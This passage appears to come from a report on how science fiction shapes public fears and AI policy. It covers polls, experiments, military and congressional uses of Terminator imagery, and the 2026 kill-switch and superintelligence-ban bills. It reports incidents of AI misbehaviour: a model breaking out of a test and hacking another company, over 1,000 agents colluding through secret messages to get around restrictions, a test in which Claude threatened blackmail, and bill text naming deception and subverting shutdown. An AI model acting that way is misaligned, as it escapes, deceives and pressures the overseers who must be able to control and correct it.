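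In interviews, 50 of 60 students in Budapest used science fiction to talk about AI. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the words "killer robots" had no significant effect on what people supported. These results are compatible because the interviews mainly show what people can describe, not what they support. A student who compares the future to *The Matrix* and then calls the film exaggerated fits both findings.

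The experiment also measured only the effect of one more reminder. Nearly everyone in both halves of the American sample had probably already heard of killer robots, just as Budapest students who had never seen *The Terminator* knew its plot. If such films made the whole public slightly more wary decades ago, both halves would have been equally wary, and the label would have added nothing. The result therefore rules out a large effect of the label but not an earlier effect of the films. Measuring that would require a comparison group that had never come across these stories, which would be very hard to find.

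Opposite reactions can also cancel out. Suppose a reminder of killer robots raised opposition by 10 points in a fifth of people and lowered it by 10 points in another fifth who found the comparison silly. The average would not change. In Budapest, some students did react against the films (the boomerang effect), but there were so few of them that their reaction could hide only a small increase in fear.

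People also draw on films more when they have to describe a whole scenario. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, only 11% mentioned science fiction, and nearly half gave answers such as "robots" or "computer". Such short answers don't require a plot, but a student asked to describe a whole terrible future needs one, and *The Terminator* provides it.

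The evidence that fiction affects imagination is better than the evidence that it affects opinions about AI. The effect on imagination could still matter in politics, because people who can describe only disasters can say what a government should prevent but will find it harder to say what it should build. They may also overlook less dramatic problems, as the Royal Society report warned. In Budapest, students said little about present problems such as biased algorithms until they had used AI themselves.

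### When a warning sounds like a film

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble science fiction. The students' habit of placing machine uprisings a century or two away is consistent with this, since people tend to do less about threats that seem remote. Someone who expects rogue machines in 2150 might pay little attention to a model that breaks into real computers in 2026. But the interviews did not test whether films caused this attitude, and some students may have just thought the technology would take that long.

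Young and Carpenter's experiment provides a little evidence against the idea that the words "killer robots" make autonomous weapons sound like fantasy. If they did, people who read them should have taken the danger less seriously and opposed the weapons less, but the words had no significant effect in either direction.

A technology's resemblance to fiction can also help its critics. Nader and colleagues give the example of a robot dog that New York's police acquired from Boston Dynamics in 2020. It reminded many residents of the machines that hunt people in "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror*, and City Council members mentioned the likeness when they denounced the police's decision. The city ended the contract in April 2021. Critics also had other objections to the robot, so the episode may have helped them express their opposition rather than caused it.

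Jenny Kitzinger, who studied how British people discuss biotechnology, found that most did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen. She criticised the "sci-fi alibi", the habit of dismissing public concern about a technology by blaming films. On her account, the problem may lie less with the worried public than with officials and scientists who assume that films caused the worry. A direct test would give two groups the same report of a real AI incident, mention *The Terminator* to only one of them, and ask both how serious the incident was.

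## Which futures people fear, and which messages move them

Polls can show which futures people fear, but not whether films made them afraid of AI. In 2019 Cave and colleagues published a survey of 1,078 British adults. Those who had heard of AI rated eight statements from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), with one statement for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's scheme. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and scores of 8 to 10 as excited.

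| Statement | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |

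Obsolescence worried more people than an uprising did, and ease drew the most excitement. The obsolescence statement was not only about jobs, so its 51% could reflect a fear of mass automation, passive abundance or both. The uprising statement was mild, suggesting only that computers might become "more powerful than us", which doesn't have to mean an attack. The survey did not cover surveillance.

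Two of the supposed hopes, smarter weapons and an AI that acts as a perfect friend, worried more people than they excited. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### What Americans fear in 2026

Most of the recent polls on these fears come from the United States. In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned, almost the same as a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes had improved for two years but cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

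General poll questions about AI don't reveal which future people have in mind. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to several people for a news story about the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*. Kelly Opp, in New Mexico, thought AI could make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, though the pace of its development didn't bother her.

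AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be to the government. About eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These answers don't show that people fear a takeover as much as unemployment, because respondents could call every goal important, and people may want protection against something they don't expect to happen.

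Answers to questions about jobs show the clearest trend. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Generation Z was the most pessimistic, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the next 20 years and found that the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose only from 58% to 63%.

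In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents said AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to replace human workers, and 78% said the companies wanted more power for themselves. Fewer said the aim was to advance science and medicine (71%) or make tasks easier (68%). People who gave the first two answers fear the machines' owners more directly than the machines themselves, as in *Player Piano*.

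Estimates of how many people fear a takeover depend heavily on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when polled on whether they are concerned about losing control of AI, usually about 60% of people say they are. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the 27% figure is a better guide to what they expect, and the 60% figure to what they want prevented.

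Pollsters mostly ask about surveillance in terms of privacy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Opinion on job creation was less lopsided, with 56% saying AI hurts and 21% saying it helps. Majorities in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also expected AI to put their personal information at risk. But someone who worries about privacy may be thinking of a stolen password or a targeted advertisement, so these answers are only indirect evidence that people fear the constant surveillance Orwell described.

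Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers decisions closer to the scoring in "Nosedive". Fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would give AI no part in it. Yet 27% use AI every day, so Americans seem to object more to AI having authority over them than to the technology itself.

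On dependence, Pew found in June 2025 that 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, two-thirds of Americans feared that people might replace human relationships with AI companions. These questions cover lost skill and alienation, but not the more dangerous part of the passive-abundance scenario, in which people can no longer repair or switch off the system they depend on.

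Few polls make people choose between futures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who had to choose leaned towards worrying about economic disruption rather than AI escaping human control. This fits other polls, in which far more people expect lost jobs or privacy than extinction. But those polls compare a mild version of mass automation, "fewer jobs", with the worst version of a takeover. It would be fairer to ask the same people about equally severe versions of all four scenarios.

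### Worry without urgency

A worry affects politics more if it has salience, meaning that people rank it high among important problems. AI has little salience. In a March 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation, 81% about healthcare and 73% about unemployment.

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all voters, 27% thought AI was likely to end humanity, but a quarter thought so and still left it off their list. Only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. They make up roughly a third of the voters who named AI, not much more than the 27% in the whole sample. The figures are rounded and the group is small, so the true share among those who named AI could be a quarter or nearly a half. Still, believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to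 do surprisingly little to make it a political priority.

Some of these voters may think that nobody can do anything about it, like the British respondents who felt they had no influence. Others may say "likely" to a pollster without much thought. The ranking may also understate how much AI matters to voters, because someone who expects to lose a job to a machine could name unemployment or the economy as the top issue.

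### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

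Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

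A ranking like this can't show how persuasive any message is, because one of the 18 would come first even if none of them worked. The wording of a single message can also change a theme's result. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one line, in which the speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that line, people picked the theme as most and least compelling about equally often. Extinction might also have done better with three different messages.

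Picking a message in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to act on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore produce less political action than its first place suggests. The test included no theme on surveillance or dependence, although concern about children partly overlaps with dependence. In an earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

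The researchers are not neutral, because they want the public to demand regulation of AI. They hope that safety tests, independent audits and other rules introduced because of everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so the weakness of extinction messages contradicts their own experience, but it supports the campaign strategy they recommend. They explain this weakness partly by people's reluctance to think about death, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI.

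### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection to extinction messages is that they hold attention so well that they distract from other harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". One expert whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show whether doing so reduces concern about other harms.

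Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

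Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and that concern rose slightly in the first experiment. Whatever they had read, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally serious if they happened.

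In one exception, people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would look significant by chance even if no effect existed. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop.

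This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the distraction argument also concerns newspapers, research funders and parliaments, which have limited space, money and time, and so face harder trade-offs between topics than individual readers do. The experiments also measured the effect of one short reading, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

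*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. The experts thought AI was much more likely to favour certain groups of people, rating this at 67 on a scale from -100 to 100, while the public rated it at 13.

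The German public may underrate discrimination by AI, but the study doesn't show that stories about extinction are the reason. People who have never had a loan refused by a program may not think of discrimination. The experts' answers are also an imperfect standard, because the experts were a convenience sample and gave their views on losing control of AI well before the incidents of 2026.

### Differences between countries

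Fear of mass automation may depend on what happens to people who lose their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. They point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than American workers. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Seismic's own survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland found slightly more concern about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%).

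Brauner and colleagues describe a 2021 survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in developed countries mostly expressed worry or thought of AI as futuristic, while those in developing countries were more often excited. South Koreans emphasised how useful AI would be.

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States on AI in war. The survey used four categories of story adapted from Cave and Dihal: dominance, uprising, alienation and gratification. Most people in all four countries knew the stories. Dominance, in which AI provides smarter weapons, was the best known and had influenced people's thinking the most. Uprising came second everywhere except Japan.

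The Japanese answers show why it is risky to guess a country's fears from its popular culture. Most of the people there who explained their views were critical of military AI, and several rejected war altogether, even though Japan is famous for friendly robots. About a third said that none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named other stories, mostly films such as *Enthiran* (2010), about a robot that turns on its maker.

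Indians were also the most positive about military AI, and some said it would protect their soldiers. In the 2018 and 2020 Ipsos surveys that Bode and colleagues cite, India was the only country where more people supported autonomous weapons than opposed them. A story about a robot uprising can evidently be popular in a country where many people support autonomous weapons.

In the survey, 57% of Indians, 51% of Americans and 39% of the French said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. The paper's conclusion lists France among the countries where most people said so, although 39% is not a majority. About half of the Japanese were unsure. These answers are weak evidence of real influence, because people are poor judges of where their opinions come from. When asked to explain, between 42% and 76% of respondents in each country said they didn't know.

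Some of the national differences may come from the survey itself. Indian respondents answered in English, which excludes most of the population, and some pasted in text that an AI seemed to have written. Bode and colleagues also note that people in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers in polls.

In their own words, people in all four countries often said they feared that AI would malfunction or that people with bad intentions would misuse it. Cave and Dihal's categories don't capture these fears well. One American wrote that it would be very dangerous for one powerful person to control military AI. Bode and colleagues conclude that the image of the Terminator may have less influence than many researchers assume. Their survey was about weapons, but the CBS poll found a similar suspicion of the people in charge of civilian AI.

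## Takeover imagery in weapons talks and AI legislation

Presidents, generals and legislators leave more records than voters do, and a directive, hearing transcript or press release sometimes lets a historian trace a decision back to a film. Usually the records show only that an official mentioned *The Terminator*. Officials have done so for different reasons, including to argue for building autonomous weapons.

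### Two presidents at Camp David

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager searching for unreleased computer games dials into the military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and the computer, which can't tell the game from a real attack, prepares to launch. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Officials then spent more than a year on a policy for protecting government computers, which Reagan signed in September 1984 as directive NSDD-145.

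Few films about runaway machines have as clear a link to a policy as *WarGames*. Kaplan names the question asked, the man who had to answer it and the directive that followed. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had already explained in 1967 how outsiders could break into shared computers, and the screenwriters consulted him. But the president apparently first heard of the risk through the film.

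The Reagan administration's directive dealt with break-ins but not with the film's other danger, that generals have replaced the men in the missile silos with a machine. It also gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian government computers, and members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency having that much access. In 1987 Congress passed a law giving most of the civilian work to the National Bureau of Standards.

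The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is much weaker. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October, and an opinion article for Fox News quotes Reed's remark as a prominent example of fiction leading to regulation.

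The dates don't support the idea that the film prompted the order. The film reached cinemas on 12 July 2023. Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, and by 21 July the White House had announced safety commitments from seven companies and said it was preparing an order. Reed's "if" also implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. The order's best-known rule required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and nothing in the plot resembles that rule. The film may have strengthened Biden's interest, but there is no record that it changed anything he signed.

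### Campaigners, diplomats and generals

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 at UN meetings in Geneva, under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Wall Street Journal covered the first round under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the subtitle of *Terminator 2*. A coalition of non-profit groups, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began calling for a ban in 2013, and its critics said it was exploiting fears from films.

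Charli Carpenter examined this accusation before she and Young ran their survey on the words "killer robots". For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended the campaign's main events. Films had inspired the campaigners less than the critics assumed. Many had worked on earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, and they had similar worries about the new weapons, such as who would be held responsible for civilian deaths. They found science fiction more useful for small talk. Campaigners, diplomats and supporters of the weapons all knew the same films, so a shared joke made it easier for opponents to start a conversation.

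Campaigners accused of getting their ideas from films have a reason to deny it, so Carpenter's observations at events are a useful check on the interviews. The campaign did use films for publicity. Mary Wareham, its coordinator, published one article in 2014 about the new *RoboCop* film and another about science fiction becoming reality. But using a film to attract attention doesn't mean that campaigners got their ideas from it.

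The *Terminator* films also include a friendlier robot that supporters of autonomous weapons can point to. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy, obeys his orders and disables a crowd of armed police without killing any of them. Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode compared the first two films with US written statements to the Geneva talks between 2014 and 2022, and found hopeful stories about what they call "machine guardians". The American statements presented autonomous weapons as a way to protect people from harm, carry out human commanders' decisions and use force more accurately than a person could. A 2018 American paper, for example, was devoted to the weapons' "humanitarian benefits".

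Watts and Bode show that the *Terminator* films contain material for both sides of the argument, but not that American diplomats got their case from Hollywood. Armed forces had been praising the accuracy of guided bombs for decades, so a diplomat who had never seen *Terminator 2* could have written the same statement. The resemblance may still help such a case sound familiar to people who know the film.

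Pentagon officials have named the films openly. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Work reasoned that if a rival lets machines fire without human approval, they will react sooner than people can, and the slower side will lose even if its judgement is better. This argument doesn't depend on the film, and it resembles Hendrycks's account of competitive pressure. But "Terminators" is a poor name for the threat, because no rival has any and nobody could check whether one was about to get them, whereas intelligence officers can look for a drone that selects its own targets.

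General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the same film in 2016 to raise a moral problem he called the "Terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine with AI if it could kill. He worried about adversaries too, but in 2017 he told senators that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. The two Pentagon officials drew different lessons from the same image, so the image alone can't have determined their views.

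Reynolds worries that this kind of talk makes faster weapons development seem like the way to stay safe and distracts from more ordinary uses of AI. Project Maven, for instance, analyses data that helps people choose targets, and the software company Palantir says Ukraine has used its products for targeting. Reynolds gives good evidence of how officials talk, but no evidence that a film reference won funding for a weapon. Lieutenant General John Shanahan even treated fiction as an obstacle, telling Congress that people who had never used military AI thought of it as science fiction and that he needed them to believe it was real.

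### A *Matrix* clip in Congress

In June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from the *Matrix* series in which Agent Smith has copied himself into an army. He warned about a rogue AI army that had escaped human control, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to humans.

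He was already writing the bill, so the clip didn't prompt it. The clip was there to hold the audience's attention, and it was a bad illustration because Smith hates people, while an AI with a badly specified goal can be dangerous without hating anyone. Other members asked better questions, based on real research. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked Jack Clark of Anthropic about the test in which Claude threatened blackmail, and said Clark's answer had not made him feel much better. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Thirteen months later, Moran co-sponsored a bill to require an off switch for advanced AI. He had seen the clip too, but his question suggests he was thinking about something else.

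### Does fiction distort regulation?

A film can also make a proposal sound foolish. In March 1983, the day after Reagan announced a plan for shooting down nuclear missiles, Senator Edward Kennedy attacked his "reckless Star Wars schemes", and "Star Wars" became the plan's nickname. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a more substantial objection in 1985, when he resigned from the programme's computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Congress still funded the research for years.

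Some opponents of AI regulation now argue that legislators who know AI partly through disaster films overestimate the danger and demand strict rules, which may outlast the fear. A temporary pause is hard to lift because people prefer to leave things as they are, and a licensing system favours large companies that can afford the paperwork. The Fox News article adds that society would lose the benefits of AI, and compares treating fictional AI as real to confusing a teddy bear with a grizzly.

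Films do favour disasters, and a pause or a licence has real costs whatever the reason for it. The claim about legislators is the weak point, because hardly any evidence shows that films have changed their votes. The Fox News article cites Biden's evening at Camp David and Senator Richard Blumenthal's remark at a 2023 hearing that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy". It accuses Blumenthal of equating fiction with fact, but he was distinguishing between them. The article also relies on a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which is also an imagined future, though an optimistic one.

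Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate in February 2026, "I know this may sound like science fiction" (Congressional Record, 2026). He then cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other experts who had told him that people could lose control of AI. Citing experts doesn't prove the claim, but it lets senators examine Hinton's reasons and ask who disagrees with him.

A fair test of an argument that invokes a film is whether it holds up without the film. Reagan's directive made sense without *WarGames*, because outsiders really could break into government computers. Work's question also holds up. Krishnamoorthi's rogue army does not, although his bill might. Opponents' arguments have to pass the same test, and "that's just *The Terminator*" fails because it gives no reason beyond the comparison to the film.

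### The bills of 2026

In the summer of 2026 members of Congress began to propose laws against runaway AI in quick succession.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that one of its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases its Astra model. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
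| About 8 September | Current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI warn publicly of existential risks |
| 14 September | President Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax |
| 16 September | Senator Rand Paul blocks a second kill switch bill |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish their bill |

The incidents can explain why the bills came in one summer, but *The Terminator* can't, because it had been around for 42 years by then. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) noted that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's admission. Two days is very little time to write a law, so the incident may have determined the bill's timing but not its content.

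The sponsors also point to events in their own explanations. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked other companies, and names no film. In it, Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on an existing bill to have the government assess AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

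Sponsors and supporters mostly took their comparisons from real life. Sanders spoke of Chernobyl and a pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had testified at the 2025 hearing, compared a kill switch to the brakes that let a car go fast. Those who mentioned the films were often journalists. SiliconANGLE remarked on the likeness to Hollywood science fiction, and Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, began an explanation of the law with the *Terminator* series.

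Fiction may still have affected how the sponsors described events. According to their announcement, it emerged in July that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. It quotes three messages, including "We should obey collective" and one about sacrifice. These lines would fit into a script about a robot uprising, and the sponsors presumably chose them for that effect. Duller messages might have described the breach just as accurately. Familiar plots can influence which facts people find worth repeating even when nobody names a film, but a press release isn't enough evidence to tell whether that happened here.

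Films and incidents don't explain everything, because Sanders was already worried in February, when he gave a speech that relied on conversations with researchers and statements by company leaders. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text by the advocacy group ControlAI. Solender credits the staff who spoke out in September with reviving stalled bills. Some AI company employees endorsed the ban itself. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Warnings from insiders seem to have made lawmakers more receptive to legislation, and the break-ins made those warnings harder to dismiss.

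### What the superintelligence bill would ban

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make a worldwide ban a goal of American foreign policy.

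*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. Those that the sponsors and reporters describe include deceiving people, hacking, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, changing its own functions and subverting shutdown commands.

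Whatever first made the sponsors afraid, the danger they wrote into the bill is closer to the technical literature than to *The Terminator*. None of the listed characteristics involves Skynet's self-awareness, hatred of humanity or robot bodies. Resisting shutdown comes from Russell's argument as much as from the film, and AI companies have described deception and hacking in their own tests and incident reports.

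Another problem with the wording is that it covers a system that only "matches" people, which would usually count as AGI, not superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the permanent ban could cover a product that was already on sale.

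*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, finds the same fault in the precursors. The first precursor is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw existing systems. It would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy them, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

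Reason also makes a weaker objection, that the bill punishes what a system could do and not what it has done. Governments already restrict weapons-grade uranium before anyone builds a bomb with it. But an inspector can measure uranium, while people disagree about when AI "greatly" accelerates research. In early November Casar called on X for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The timing suggests that a measurement, rather than a film, again prompted the call. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a narrower bill on the subject should be a priority for the new Congress. That bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which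 the original never does.

### Pulling the plug

Most people would conclude from Skynet's story that AI needs an off switch. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to contain or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the government order a shutdown in an emergency. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and submit models for testing before release.

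A shutdown switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. According to Sanders and Casar, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its 1,000 agents were doing. A company also can't recall a model that others have already copied. The duties to test models and report incidents are less dramatic than a shutdown, but they address these problems earlier, when a shutdown would still be easy.

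John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had his own version, the AI Emergency Button Act. He asked for unanimous consent to advance it, a procedure that a single senator can stop (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, calling it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The headlines at Fox News and in Lower (2026), *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, for the conservative site RedState, mentioned the Terminator. Paul's stated objection, that the Senate had held no proper debate, would apply to a bill on any industry.

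Other opponents attacked the motives of the people giving the warnings. Trump compared the idea of an AI takeover to the investigations and impeachments that he calls hoaxes. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republicans told reporters the companies were after money. That suspicion is reasonable, since companies can gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. But it doesn't explain why employees would endorse a ban on their employers' most ambitious product, and it isn't evidence about whether the break-ins happened.

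### Do such visions narrow the choices?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev argue that visions of AI limit what governments consider, even when nobody mentions a film. They compare three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction, wants governments to build a global "off switch" for superintelligence development. The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto promises abundance if regulators don't interfere, and associates critics with Luddites and the Terminator. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

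Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each of the three texts treats one future as nearly certain unless people adopt its remedy, which leaves little room for trying a rule, watching what happens and changing it. They see similar assumptions in actual policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts uses into risk categories in advance, although a supposedly low-risk system can do harm in an unexpected setting.

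One text for each movement is a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. They also use the word "deterministic" too broadly. A claim that disaster will come unless people act is a warning in Jonas's sense, which only makes sense if people can choose. Nor is a rule deterministic just because it is written before the harm occurs, as building codes are.

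The bills of 2026 offer a rough test of whether the vision of a takeover narrowed the debate to an off switch. The variety of proposals suggests it did not. Sanders and Casar proposed a ban, while Common Dreams describes the Stop Rogue AI Act as a plan for voluntary standards. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted government assessments, and another bipartisan pair was promoting a broad bill called the Frontier Act. The range of subjects may have shrunk, however. Sanders's February speech covered lost jobs, lonely children and the power use of data centres as well as loss of control, and he proposed to stop building data centres. His September bill was mainly about dangerous capabilities. That fits the narrowing claim, but he could also address the other problems in separate bills.

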